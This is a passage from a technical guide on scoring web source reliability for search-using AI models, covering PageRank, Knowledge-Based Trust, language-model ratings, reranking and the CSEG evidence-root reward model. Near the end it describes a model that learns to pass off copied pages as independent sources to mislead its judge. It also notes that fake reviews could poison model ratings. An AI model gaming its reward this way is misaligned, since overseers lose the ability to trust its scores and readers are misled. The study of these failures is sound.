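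The criticism that these criteria favor institutions is harder to answer. Corrections pages, separate opinion sections and published ownership details suit an organization with a staff, and a careful scientist who blogs alone may have none of them. Wikipedia's editors and Google's raters both look for reputation, which takes years to build and comes more easily to large organizations writing in English. Defenders can fairly reply that readers can see these signs before anyone checks the claims, and that a publisher with something to lose has a reason to avoid errors. But these arguments are about averages and may not hold for a particular site. To test this, a developer could check a sample of claims from low-rated and unrated sites in each subject and language, and raise the scores of those that turn out to be accurate.

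## Scoring the reliability of web sources automatically

Rating services cover tens of thousands of news sites, but a model that searches the web can retrieve pages from millions of sites, most of which have no human rating. Software can score many more sites based on the links between them, the facts they state, or a language model's ratings. A site can score high by one method and low by another.

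### Counting links

PageRank, which Google's founders developed in the late 1990s, scores a page by the links that point to it. A link from a high-scoring page counts for more, and a page divides its influence equally among the pages it links to. The score of a page p is

PR(p) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ PR(q)/L(q)

N is the total number of pages, the sum covers every page q that links to p, and L(q) is the number of links on q. The constant d is usually 0.85. The formula describes someone who clicks a random link 85% of the time and jumps to a random page the other 15%. PR(p) is the share of time this person spends on p in the long run.

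Suppose the web has only three pages. One publishes a hoax, and the other two debunk it and link to it. The hoax page links to one of its critics to attack it. With d at 0.85, the hoax page scores 0.49, the critic it attacks scores 0.46, and the other critic scores 0.05. The two critics are equally accurate, but one scores about nine times as high as the other because the hoax page links to it. The formula doesn't depend on why somebody made a link or whether the page is correct.

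Links carry some information about reliability, since careful writers tend to link to pages they trust, but they also reflect popularity. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) reports that 14 of 15 popular celebrity gossip sites had PageRank scores in the top 15% of websites.

### Learning trust from agreement on facts

Dong and colleagues at Google wanted to score a site by the accuracy of what it states, which is hard to do without a list of true facts. Their method assumes that a site is trustworthy if its facts are correct, and that a fact is probably correct if trustworthy sites state it. Because this reasoning is circular, a program can start with a guess about each site, use it to estimate which facts are true, use those estimates to revise the guesses, and repeat.

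TruthFinder, which Xiaoxin Yin, Jiawei Han and Philip Yu published in 2007, is an early method for scoring websites automatically. In its simplest form, it calculates the chance that a fact is true as one minus the chance that every site stating it is wrong. If two sites have trust scores of 0.8 and 0.6, a fact they both state gets a score of 1 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.92. Each site's new trust score is the average score of the facts it states. An adjustment lowers a fact's score when other sites contradict it.

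Knowledge-Based Trust defines a site's accuracy A as the probability that it gives the correct answer to a question, if it gives any answer. A site that covers few subjects therefore loses nothing for its silence on the rest. Suppose a question has one correct answer and n possible wrong ones. The site gives the correct answer with probability A and each wrong answer with probability (1 − A)/n. When it states an answer, it multiplies that answer's weight by the ratio of these two probabilities:

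nA / (1 − A)

This is the same kind of ratio that measured how far a single report should move a reader's belief.

The example below uses invented sites that give the opening years of four bridges. Each bridge could have opened in any of 11 years, so n is 10. All of Archive's dates are correct, but the program's input does not include this fact.

| Bridge | Archive | Guide | Blog |
|---|---|---|---|
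| North | 1901 | 1901 | 1905 |
| South | 1912 | 1912 | 1910 |
| East | 1923 | 1923 | 1923 |
| West | 1934 | no date | 1937 |

The program starts every site at an accuracy of 0.8, the default in Knowledge-Based Trust, so each statement has a weight of 10 × 0.8 / 0.2 = 40. For North Bridge, two sites support 1901, so its weight is 40 × 40 = 1,600. The year 1905 has a weight of 40, and the nine years that no site mentions have a weight of 1 each. The probability of 1901 is 1,600 / 1,649, or 97%. For West Bridge, 1934 and 1937 each have a weight of 40, so each has a probability of 40 / 89, or 45%.

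A site's new accuracy is the average probability of the dates it gave. Archive's is the average of 97%, 97%, nearly 100% and 45%, or about 0.85. Guide's rises to 0.98, and Blog's falls to 0.37. In the second round, these accuracies give a statement a weight of about 56 if it comes from Archive, 494 from Guide and 6 from Blog. The probability that West Bridge opened in 1934 is now 56 / (56 + 6 + 9), or 79%.

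| | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive's accuracy | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Guide's accuracy | 0.80 | 0.98 | above 0.99 |
| Blog's accuracy | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Probability of 1901 for North Bridge | | 97% | 99.9% |
| Probability of 1934 for West Bridge | | 45% | 79% |

A simple vote could not settle the date of West Bridge, because each proposed year is supported by one site. The program chooses between them using Blog's poor record on the other bridges. However, Archive scores lower than Guide, although neither made a mistake, because Archive gave a date for a bridge that Guide left out. A specialist site that publishes facts few others cover can score lower for the same reason.

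### Knowledge-Based Trust on the real web

Dong and colleagues applied a more elaborate version to 2.8 billion statements that 16 programs had extracted from over two billion pages. Each statement had three parts, such as (Barack Obama, nationality, USA). The extraction programs made far more mistakes than the websites did, so a site could be rated less trustworthy because of a statement that never appeared on it. In one example, five programs process eight pages about Obama and extract "USA" 12 times and "Kenya" 12 times, though four of the pages list his nationality as USA and only two as Kenya. The Google system therefore estimated each program's error rate separately from each site's.

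It found enough statements to score 5.6 million websites, a little over a fifth of the 26 million in the data. To check the scores, the researchers read ten statements from each of 100 sites that had scored above 0.9. They judged 85 of the sites trustworthy. Another 12 failed because too many of their statements were trivial. One of these, a Hindi film site, gave the language of each film as Hindi. Trivial statements raised these sites' scores in the same way that padding can raise a biography's factuality score.

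Only 20 of the 85 trustworthy sites had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and across 2,000 randomly chosen sites, PageRank and Knowledge-Based Trust scores were almost unrelated. All 15 gossip sites fell in the bottom half for Knowledge-Based Trust. These results show that the method can find accurate sites that few people link to. They provide less evidence about whether its low scores are fair, because the detailed check covered only high-scoring sites.

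The method also works only for facts that fit the three-part form and have one correct answer. It can check where an actor was born, but it would probably miss a page's advice about giving honey to a baby, so a site could score highly for accurate birthplaces and dates and still give dangerous medical advice.

### When sites copy an error

Suppose Guide does no research and copies all four of Blog's dates. In the first round, two sites support each of Blog's wrong dates and only Archive supports the correct ones, so Archive's dates for North, South and West each have a probability of about 2%. Archive's estimated accuracy falls to 0.27, while Blog's and Guide's rise to 0.98. After the second round, Archive is at 0.25 and the other two are above 0.999. The program now gives three wrong dates a probability close to 1, which further rounds would only increase, and it gives the lowest score to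 the only site that got every date right.

The mistake comes from multiplying Blog's weight by Guide's, as if each site had found the date separately. A program that accounted for the copying would count the pair once, and the competing dates for North Bridge would start out tied. Dong and colleagues' method assumes that sites are independent. They acknowledge that some websites copy from others, and that nobody had yet managed to run copy detection on billions of sources.

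The researchers tried setting each site's starting value by comparing its statements with Freebase, a large database of facts that Google owned, instead of starting every site at 0.8. If this had started Archive at 0.99 and the other two at 0.5, Archive's date for North Bridge would have begun with a probability of 90%, despite the copying. On the real data, the change roughly halved the average squared error in the estimated probabilities, from 0.105 to 0.054. Freebase also supplied many of the answers used to test the estimates, so these figures may overstate the improvement. The comparison doesn't help with sites on subjects that Freebase doesn't cover.

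### Asking a language model

A language model can often rate a well-known website from its name alone, because the model's training data contains many descriptions of such sites. In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, Yang and Menczer (2023) asked models to rate 7,523 news sites this way. The updated study covers nine 2024 models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Each model gave a site a score from 0 to 1, or −1 if it had no information about the site.

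Yang and Menczer compared these scores with the combined human ratings that Lin and colleagues compiled. They used a rank correlation, which compares only the order in which two raters put the sites. The models' ratings had an average correlation of 0.79 with one another but only 0.50 with the human ratings. Some human rating services agree with one another less than that, but a good rater should match the combined ratings more closely than it matches any single service's ratings.

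Yang and Menczer suspect that the models summarise descriptions of each site in their training data, which would explain why models from different companies agree. If so, a developer gains little by averaging several models' scores, because they are all based on much the same descriptions. Someone could also influence the scores by publishing fake reviews of news sites for future models to learn from.

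The models had much less information about unpopular sites. Only 41% of the sites received ratings from all nine models, and each company's larger models declined to give ratings more often than its smaller ones. The smaller models made more mistakes, such as rating a site they had failed to identify. Five of the nine misidentified aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site, as the Animal Legal Defense Fund's. Declining is the better behavior, but a system still needs a way to handle pages from sources without scores.

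Seven of the nine models also favored left-leaning American sites over right-leaning ones, relative to the human ratings. When Yang and Menczer told the models to answer as Republicans, all nine favored right-leaning sites instead. Telling them to answer as political independents brought most of them closer to the human ratings. Since one line in a prompt can change the scores this much, a developer should probably compute them separately from the user's conversation, so that the user's politics can't affect them.

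### Which way of asking works best

In *AuthorityBench*, Yao, Zhang and Bi (2026) tested different ways of asking language models to rate web sources. (Another benchmark with the same name is about citation bias.) They collected 10,000 web domains, including news, government, education, shopping and social media sites, and used each domain's PageRank on a scale from 0 to 9 as the correct answer. Five fairly small models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families judged the domains one at a time, in pairs, or in lists of up to ten. For pairs and lists, the models either put the domains in order or gave each one a score. The researchers repeated every test with text from the websites added to the prompt.

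The table gives the rank correlation with PageRank for the smallest and largest Qwen3 models, which have 8 billion and 32 billion parameters.

| Way of judging | 8B, name only | 8B, with text | 32B, name only | 32B, with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One domain, scored | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Pairs, choosing one | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Pairs, scoring both | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
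| Lists, ranking | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Lists, scoring all | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.74 | 0.63 |

Scoring domains in pairs usually worked best, but comparing ten domains in every possible pair takes 45 requests, whereas scoring them as a list takes one. Yao and colleagues therefore recommend lists with scores as the best trade-off between performance and number of requests. The format affected the larger model's results much less. Some of the smaller model's bad results came from failing to answer in the required form, especially when it had to choose between two domains.

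Adding text made the judgments of pairs and lists worse in most cases. Yao and colleagues suggest that several long, varied texts in one prompt make the model focus on surface features such as style, which has little to do with a site's authority. The results for single domains fit this explanation, because adding one text did little harm and sometimes helped.

The exception was pairs of domains with similar PageRank scores. With names alone, the larger Qwen3 model ordered only 36% of these pairs correctly when it scored both domains, and adding text raised this to 75%. Yao and colleagues conclude that text helps when the name gives no clear answer, but the result with names alone was worse than guessing, which would have been right half the time. Tied scores don't seem to explain this, because the same model got only 37% right when it had to choose one domain. For some unknown reason, it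 tended to rank the domain with fewer links higher, so the improvement from adding text is hard to interpret.

A larger problem is that PageRank measures a site's standing rather than its reliability. The 34 social media domains in the collection had an average PageRank of 6.0, while the 378 government domains averaged 5.7. By this standard, a model that scored government sites above social media would be wrong. The models gave government domains average scores of 8 or 9. For example, the larger Qwen3 model gave a 9 to the education department of Xinjiang, China, which had a PageRank of 2.

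Yao and colleagues believe that the models were right in such cases and PageRank was wrong. That is reasonable, but it means that a model whose scores correlate more closely with PageRank is not necessarily a better judge of reliability. The prompts asked about credibility, official status and public recognition, while PageRank reflects only links. Some of the PageRank values also look wrong. Spotify's site had a value of 0, although it is among the best known in the world.

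### Scoring a site by reading its articles

A new website has few links and no reputation, so the other methods have little evidence to use. In *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026) scored sites from their articles without giving the system the sites' identities. They used 25,141 articles from 300 sites, divided equally among sites that Media Bias/Fact Check had rated low, medium and high in credibility.

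For each article, a Llama model checked the facts against Google results and looked for propaganda, political bias and misleading headlines. Recent articles counted for more, with a weight of 1/(k + 1) for an article k years older than the site's latest. A decision tree, which sorts cases with a series of simple tests, then combined the results into a rating for the site. The ratings matched those of Media Bias/Fact Check for 88% of the sites, or 83% without the weighting by date. For 60 sites with articles published after the Llama model's release, 92% of the ratings matched.

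Asked to rate sites from at most five articles each, GPT-5.5 matched only 59% of Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, where random guessing would match 33%. Comparing it with the decision tree is unfair, because the tree had learned from other sites where Media Bias/Fact Check draws the line between categories, while GPT-5.5 had to guess. The results suggest that checking a site's articles can replace reputation as a way to judge reliability when the site has no reputation, to the extent that one rating service's judgment is a good guide.

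The share of a site's articles that were factual contributed most to the decision tree's ratings, followed by the share without propaganda. The site's rank by incoming links contributed less than half a percent, and its page design, which had impressed many participants in Wineburg and McGrew's study, contributed nothing.

But the system needs enough articles from a site to rate it accurately. It rated Fox News highly credible, although Media Bias/Fact Check rates it low, because the data contained only one Fox News article, which was factual and neutral. Eldifrawi and colleagues examined one round of testing closely and found no errors on sites with eight or more articles. Checking that many articles, with a search for each, is also much slower than looking up a link count, so a developer would have to do it before users ask questions.

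### Putting a score to use

In another example with invented numbers, a user asks when a village mill closed, and a search finds four pages. The local history society correctly gives the year as 1962, but it has a middling reliability score because few sites link to it and no rating service has reviewed it.

| Page | Year given | Relevance to the question | Reliability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local history society | 1962 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
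| National newspaper | 1965 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Travel site | 1965 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Another travel site | 1965 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

**Filtering** removes every page that scores below a cutoff. A cutoff of 0.6 leaves only the newspaper, so the model answers 1965 with no sign that anyone disagrees. If all the pages on an obscure subject fall below the cutoff, the model has nothing left to cite.

Filtering can still improve accuracy a lot when the search results contain many bad pages. Yao and colleagues wrote 120 yes-or-no questions on subjects prone to misinformation, such as whether drinking water with meals harms digestion. They paired each question with ten Bing results, deliberately mixing sites with high and low PageRank. A model then answered from all ten pages or from the best three by relevance, by usefulness for answering the question, or by authority. It judged authority from the web addresses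 alone. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | All ten pages | Most relevant | Most useful | Most authoritative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.3 | 51.7 | 58.3 | 69.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.3 | 45.0 | 66.7 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.0 | 58.3 | 63.3 | 68.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 50.8 | 41.7 | 52.5 | 64.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.5 | 55.0 | 48.3 | 71.8 |

Choosing pages by authority raised accuracy by 13 to 17 percentage points, while choosing by relevance lowered it for four of the five models. A relevant page can still give the wrong answer. The accuracy gain is better evidence for the models' judgment of sources than the correlation with PageRank, because it is based on correct answers. With only 120 questions, each figure could easily be off by nine points, but the gain appears for every model.

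The size of the gain probably depends on the choice of questions. Yao and colleagues picked subjects on which established institutions are usually right and unknown sites are often wrong. The same filter might do harm on other subjects, such as the history of a village mill.

**Reranking** changes the order of the pages instead of removing any. A simple method multiplies relevance by reliability, which gives the newspaper 0.48, the history society 0.45 and the travel sites 0.28 each. If the model reads the top two pages, it finds both dates and can report the disagreement. If it reads only the top one, reranking has the same effect as a filter. If the developer gives reliability too much weight, a famous newspaper's passing mention would rank above a specialist's detailed page.

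**Weighted voting** takes an answer from each page and adds up the reliability scores of the pages that agree. Here 1965 gets 1.6 and 1962 gets 0.5. Even without the newspaper, the two travel sites would outvote the history society by 0.8 to 0.5, and one of them may have copied the other. Voting also requires short answers that a program can match, such as a year, so it does not suit a question about why the mill closed.

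Yao and colleagues describe several recent systems that use reliability scores. In one from 2025, Hwang and colleagues estimate scores from the inconsistencies between sources and give less weight to the unreliable ones. This method needs no rating service, but without some check for copying it can fail in the same way as in the bridge example. Deng and colleagues, also in 2025, use existing scores to reduce the model's attention to weaker sources while it writes. Their method needs access to the model's internal workings, so a developer who rents a model from another company usually could not use it.

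### Telling the model how reliable a source is

A developer can also keep all four pages and put a **label** beside each one in the prompt, such as "reliability: medium". The model can then weigh the history society's details against the newspaper's reputation, but it may not use the labels sensibly.

Yao and colleagues' experiment gives a reason for doubt, because the models apparently made little use of what they knew about the sources. When they answered from all ten pages, with each page's web address in the prompt but no separate scoring step, they were right only 51 to 58% of the time. When asked to score the addresses first, the same models could pick out the more authoritative ones, and their answers improved greatly.

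Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested more directly whether a source's credibility changes a model's confidence in an answer. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o science questions with a passage containing the correct answer. The passage came either from an authoritative source or from an anonymous post or private individual. By Bayes' rule, the more authoritative source should raise the model's confidence more.

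The models stated higher confidence when the source was more credible, but both gave more correct answers with the less credible source, so their extra confidence was misplaced. The result also depended on how Kim and colleagues measured confidence. The probability that GPT-4o assigned to the words of its answer did not properly follow the source's credibility. A system that used this probability to weigh evidence could fail to distinguish a research institute from an anonymous post.

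Other results from the same study suggest that the models do not weigh evidence as Bayes' rule requires. Passages on unrelated subjects should have no effect, but they lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 67% to 53% and its stated confidence from 0.85 to 0.71. The study also tested passages that reach the right answer by guesswork or vague memory. These raised GPT-3.5's accuracy to 85%, slightly more than proper explanations did, though its stated confidence stayed near the level it had with no passage. The model took the answer from the text with little sign of accounting for the weak reasoning.

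Both models are old, and newer ones may do better. Developers can also train a model to use credibility labels. Yao and colleagues mention Pan and colleagues (2024), who trained models on text marked with several kinds of these labels, including one for the authority of the source. This training cannot correct a wrong label, so a model that follows labels more closely will also repeat more of the scorer's mistakes.

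A familiar name can influence a model even without a label. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports that models that process both images and text associate a news outlet's identity with a level of credibility, and warns that people could exploit this to make bad content look respectable or to suppress good content. The study covers only eight outlets, mostly in English. To limit the risk, a system should identify the source by the web address it retrieved and ignore any name or logo on the page.

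All of these designs still have the history society's problem, because an unknown source and a mediocre one can get the same score. A site may score 0.5 because nobody has examined it or because half of its checked facts were wrong, and these cases need different treatment. A developer could store the amount of evidence beside each score and have the model look more closely at relevant pages from unknown sites. On the history society's page, the model might then find a scan of the notice announcing the mill's closure.

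## When sources agree, copy one another or conflict

Two travel sites gave 1965 as the year the village mill closed, and one of them may have copied the other. Agreement between pages is good evidence only if each got its information independently, and pages seldom include their sources.

### What a second source adds

Take the earlier example of a claim with a 30% chance of being true, and a site that would publish it with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false. Its report raises the chance to 66%. Now suppose a second site, just as good, investigates the claim separately and also publishes it. Out of 1,000 such claims, both sites would publish 0.9 × 0.9 × 300 = 243 true ones and 0.2 × 0.2 × 700 = 28 false ones, so

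P(true | both published) = 243 / (243 + 28) ≈ 0.90

If the second site copies the first, it repeats all 270 true claims and all 140 false ones. The chance that a claim is true stays at 66%, even after ten more copies. A program that treated five copies as separate findings would put that chance at 99.9%.

A reader often can't tell whether a site copied. If c is the chance that it did, its report multiplies the odds on the claim by

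(c + 0.9(1 − c)) / (c + 0.2(1 − c))

| Chance that the second site copied | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| 0% | 90% |
| 10% | 86% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 90% | 67% |
| 100% | 66% |

An even chance of copying removes more than half of what the second report would otherwise add.

Sites can also repeat the same mistake without copying each other, for example by relying on the same outdated register. The calculation therefore requires conditional independence, which means that once we know whether the claim is true, learning that one site published it doesn't help us predict whether the other did. Two careful sites can meet this condition and still agree most of the time, because both tend to be right.

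### Agreement among weak witnesses

People often have to rely on sources they don't much trust. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, observes that people tend to believe such sources when their reports fit together. Probability theory can show when people are right to do so.

Several unreliable witnesses can together make a fairly strong case if they haven't spoken to each other. *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* uses the example of a crime with ten suspects, each with a 10% chance of being guilty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each witness has a 20% chance of knowing who did it and otherwise names a suspect at random. A witness then names Smith with probability 0.28 if he is guilty and 0.08 if he isn't. One witness who names Smith raises the chance of his guilt from 10% to 28%, a second raises it to 58%, and a third to 83%.

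The philosopher C. I. Lewis described in 1946 how agreement among independent witnesses can make their reports more credible. Witnesses who are guessing could name any of many suspects, so they are unlikely to name the same one. Lewis thought each report needed at least a little credibility of its own. Laurence BonJour disagreed in 1985, arguing that enough agreement among independent witnesses would point to the truth even if their reports had none initially.

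On the usual definitions, Lewis was right that independent reports that are worthless individually are still worthless when they agree. A report is worthless if the witness is as likely to make it when it is false as when it is true, so the ratio of those probabilities is 1. Independent reports are combined by multiplying their ratios, so any number of worthless reports leaves the odds unchanged. For example, two witnesses who each pick one of ten suspects at random will both name Smith one time in a hundred whether or not he did it, so their agreement is not evidence that he did.

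Michael Huemer published an early version of this argument in 1997 but later decided that it didn't refute BonJour, because he came to reject its definitions of independence and of a worthless report. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, Olsson replies that the original definitions are standard in probability theory and that replacing them has a drawback. The standard definitions seem adequate for web pages. If two sites publish whatever attracts clicks, true or not, finding the same story on both gives a model no evidence that the story is true.

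### Why no measure of agreement always works

It would be convenient to give a model a single score for how well its sources agree and use it as an estimate of how likely they are to be right. Philosophers have proposed many such measures. They call the property coherence, although it has nothing to do with whether an answer is easy to follow. For two statements A and B, one measure divides the probability that both are true by the probability that at least one is:

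P(A and B) / P(A or B)

Another compares the probability that both are true with what it would be if they were unrelated:

P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B))

If two witnesses both name Smith, the first formula gives 1, its highest possible value, and the second gives 10. If one witness says "Smith or Jones" and the other says "Smith or Brown", the values fall to 0.33 and 2.5. If there were only two suspects and both witnesses named Smith, the first formula would still give 1, but the second would give only 2, because agreement is less striking when there are only two names to choose from.

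Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved in 2003 that no measure of this kind can be right in every case, and Olsson proved a similar result in 2005. Both proofs assumed favorable conditions, with independent witnesses who were each somewhat reliable. The example of the suspects shows how such a measure can fail. The table gives the chance that Smith is guilty after two witnesses name him.

| Chance that each witness knows | Ten suspects | Two suspects |
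|---|---|---|
| 20% | 58% | 69% |
| 60% | 97% | 94% |

When the witnesses are less reliable, the pair choosing from two suspects is more likely to be right, mainly because Smith was more likely to be guilty from the start. When they are more reliable, the pair choosing from ten is more likely to be right. A measure that depends only on what the witnesses say must rank the two cases the same way in both rows, so it gets one row wrong unless it scores them equally and so predicts no difference in either row. Bovens and Hartmann's proof uses sets of three reports and doesn't rely on different starting probabilities.

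These proofs show that exceptions exist, but they don't show that exceptions are common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites computer simulations by Staffan Angere in which higher agreement, on almost all the established measures, went with higher probability in most cases. Agreement is therefore a reasonable rough guide. To turn it into a probability, a developer also needs to know how reliable the sources are and whether they are independent, which can't be determined from the statements alone.

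### Tracing pages to an evidence root

Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, tried to build source independence into a training signal. Their method, CSEG, traces each cited page's support for a claim to its origin, which they call the evidence root.

Two newspaper articles that print the same press release share a root, as do a report and its paraphrase. Articles by two reporters who separately interview people about the same event have different roots. A page stating that "multiple outlets report" something has no separate root and counts under whatever it summarises. The judge looks for signs of a shared root, such as near-identical wording, the same unusual figure, or a phrase like "according to AP". Zhao and colleagues found that counting websites instead of roots was useless because nearly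 every answer passed.

A judging model receives the question, the retrieved pages and the answer with its citations. It works through a six-layer decision tree and stops at the first failure.

| Layer | What the judge checks | Label on failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The main claim has a citation to a retrieved page on the same subject | 1 |
| 2 | At least two cited pages support the claim | 2 |
| 3 | Those pages have at least two evidence roots | 3 |
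| 4 | The answer acknowledges any serious conflict between the retrieved pages | 4 |
| 5, if there is no conflict | The answer keeps to the scope and certainty of the sources | 5 |
| 5, if there is a conflict | The answer states which source supports which position | 5 |
| 6, only if there is a conflict | The answer weighs the sources' authority, date and consistency properly | 6 |

An answer that passes every layer it reaches gets a 7. When the sources don't conflict, an answer would fail layer 5 if it recommended a treatment for everyone but its sources described the treatment for early-stage patients. When they do conflict, "some sources say yes, others say no" would fail because it doesn't identify the sources.

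The researchers applied the tree to 256 answers from Yuanbao, a search assistant made by the Chinese company Tencent. All 256 had already passed an automatic check of the final answer, but 85 (33.2%) failed at layer 3 because their cited pages shared one evidence root. Another 23 had no valid citation, 4 relied on one source, 32 ignored a conflict, and 27 failed at layers 5 or 6. The remaining 85 (also 33.2%) passed every layer.

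The 85 answers with a single root had passed the check, so the shared root hadn't made them wrong. But a reader who sees three citations will probably think the claim has three times the backing it has. Because the audit included only answers that passed, it can't show whether answers with independent roots are right more often, which would be the best reason to train for them. The data are mostly Chinese and come from one service, and Zhao and colleagues warn against applying the rate elsewhere.

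### Turning the tree into a reward

The audit found few failures at the deepest layers, so the team made its own examples. It started from real questions and search results, added pages where a case needed a conflict or an independent source, and rewrote the answer to pass or to fail at a chosen layer. At first, a simple rule based on date format, length and the absence of web clutter found 90.5% of the added pages with no false alarms. A model could have learned to recognise these pages instead of judging evidence, so the team matched the style of each one to the pages around it, after which the rule found none.

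Three leading models and a group of human experts then checked the examples. From 1,856 candidates, they kept 1,160 as a benchmark.

The best reward model started as Qwen3-4B, which has four billion parameters. It learned first by imitating a larger model's correct judgments, including the reasoning, and then by reinforcement learning that rewarded each correct verdict. Its share of exactly correct labels rose from 38.3% to 54.7% after imitation and 83.9% after both stages. Only one of the 22 untrained configurations, GLM-5.3-Flash, did better. It scored 86.6%, but it has 80 times as many parameters and produced over six times as much text per judgment. The comparison somewhat favors the small model, because the team built the small model's training examples the same way as the test.

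The researchers then used this reward model to train Qwen3-8B to write answers from a fixed set of retrieved pages. A label y earned a reward of (y − 1)/6, and the reward did not depend on whether the answer was true. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged answers to 512 questions before and after 200 training steps, and the mean label rose from 2.83 to 4.19.

| Label | Answers before training | Answers after training |
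|---|---|---|
| 1 (no valid citation) | 186 | 20 |
| 2 (one source) | 42 | 4 |
| 3 (one evidence root) | 123 | 172 |
| 4 (conflict ignored) | 63 | 110 |
| 5 | 53 | 123 |
| 6 | 20 | 33 |
| 7 (passed) | 25 | 50 |

Zhao and colleagues argue that the model learned more than to format citations, since more answers reached the deeper layers. That is true, but most of the rise comes from the first two rows. Among answers that got past layer 2, the mean label rose only from 4.16 to 4.34, and the share that then failed for having a single root fell from 43% to 35%. This comparison is rough because the two groups contain different questions, but it suggests that the model mostly learned to cite at least two pages and improved less at choosing independent ones.

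The scoring may partly explain this. If all the useful pages repeat one press release, an answer that cites one of them gets a 2 and an answer that adds a reprint gets a 3, so the model is rewarded for a citation that gives the reader no new evidence. An answer based solely on the official text of a law would also get a 2, though a second source could hardly improve it. An answer that carefully explains a conflict between sources but has one root for its main claim scores lower than an answer that ignores the conflict but has two. A developer could fix the reprint problem by grouping pages by root before counting them, and the problem with laws by exempting claims for which one original record is enough.

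CSEG measures how well an answer uses the retrieved pages, not whether it is true. If two independent pages make the same error and no other retrieved page contradicts them, an answer that accurately repeats the error gets a 7. Zhao and colleagues say that developers should use CSEG alongside a check of the answer itself, and they do not claim that the training improves accuracy.

A model could also learn to pass off copies as independent sources. When all the support in the retrieved pages comes from one original source, no honest answer can score above 3, which the researchers call the honest ceiling. If an answer scores higher, either the judge made a mistake or the model has learned to mislead it. The paper proposes counting such answers but gives no figures, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement at layer 3 is real.

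### Five kinds of conflict

Pages can appear to disagree for reasons unrelated to reliability. A search for when Toyota started returns 1933, 1937 and 1955, but the full articles explain that the dates refer to different events in the company's history. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) give this example in *DRAGged into Conflicts* and argue that the right response depends on why the sources differ. They sorted 458 questions with their Google results into five categories. Two annotators labelled each question and discussed their disagreements, and a third reviewed the result.

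| Relation between the pages | Questions | What the answer should do |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | Answer directly, without hedging |
| Different but compatible answers | 115 | Combine them, without presenting a debate |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 115 | Describe each view neutrally |
| Some pages out of date | 62 | Prefer the latest information |
| Some pages false | 5 | Ignore the false pages |

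One page gave 30 May 2017 as the release date for season 5 of *Prison Break*, but the season began on 4 April and ended on 30 May. An answer that gives both dates as the release date is wrong, even if it cites a source for each. An answer about whether people are fundamentally good or evil, however, would be wrong to report only one view.

The researchers tested six model configurations. With ordinary instructions, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning mode on performed best. The cited pages supported 96% of its factual sentences, but it handled the conflict as expected on only 68% of questions, so a model can score very well on citation measures and still mishandle disagreement. The 68% rose to 77% when the model had to identify the type of conflict before answering, and to 89% when it was given the annotators' label.

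| Relation between the pages | Ordinary instructions | Model identifies the type | Model receives the correct type |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
| Compatible answers | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Conflicting opinions | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |
| Outdated or false pages | 74.2% | 75.8% | 80.3% |

Most of the gain came from conflicting opinions, where the model had tended to give only one side or strongly favor it. Looking for conflicts made the model slightly worse when there were none, and unnecessary hedging was a frequent error there. The main obstacle was recognising the type of conflict, which the best model did correctly only 65% of the time.

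The models tested are from 2025. Another model scored their responses, and it agreed with human judgments on 89% of a sample of 100. The benchmark has only five questions involving false pages, too few to show how well models reject them. Cattan and colleagues think false pages are rare among Google's top results, but a model that searches obscure subjects or uses a weaker search engine may find many more.

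### When to pick a side, report both or abstain

Classifying a conflict takes judgment, because someone who trusts a page will see its claim as one side of a debate, while someone who distrusts it will see misinformation. For a question with one correct answer, the calculation used for agreement can also help. In the earlier example, one report raised the chance that a claim was true from 30% to 66%. If an independent site denies the claim, and that denial is 4.5 times as likely when the claim is false as when it is true, the two reports cancel out and the chance returns to 30%. If the denial is 45 times as likely when the claim is false, the chance falls to about 4%, and the model should side with the denial.

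Copies can create a false majority. Suppose three pages make a claim and one equally reliable page denies it. The chance that the claim is true is 90% if all four pages are independent, but 30% if the three share one original source. This problem especially affects outdated facts because other sites have had longer to copy them, so a model should check dates and original sources before it counts pages.

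CSEG's last layer gives the judge a ranking of sources: official regulatory documents first, then independent research institutions, credible media, companies and personal blogs. This is a sensible default for drug approvals, but it would place a battery maker's admission that its batteries catch fire below a newspaper's report that they are safe. The ranking also doesn't help with the village mill, since the history society's scanned closure notice is better evidence than the national newspaper's passing mention. The model should answer 1962, cite the notice, and perhaps mention that other sites give 1965.

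Attributing each view to its source is better when sources disagree about values or when good studies reach different conclusions. Listing views side by side can mislead if one has far more evidence, so the answer should also describe that difference.

Sometimes the evidence is too weak or too evenly balanced to settle a factual question. CSEG allows an answer to pass its last layer without choosing a side if it states that the evidence is insufficient and names what is missing. A confident conclusion about medicine or law without adequate evidence fails. Cattan and colleagues have no equivalent category, and they removed the 18 questions for which Google found nothing relevant. In the mill example, if there were no notice, a good answer would be that sources give both 1962 and 1965 and that the owner's records might settle the date.

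### Scoring disagreement claim by claim

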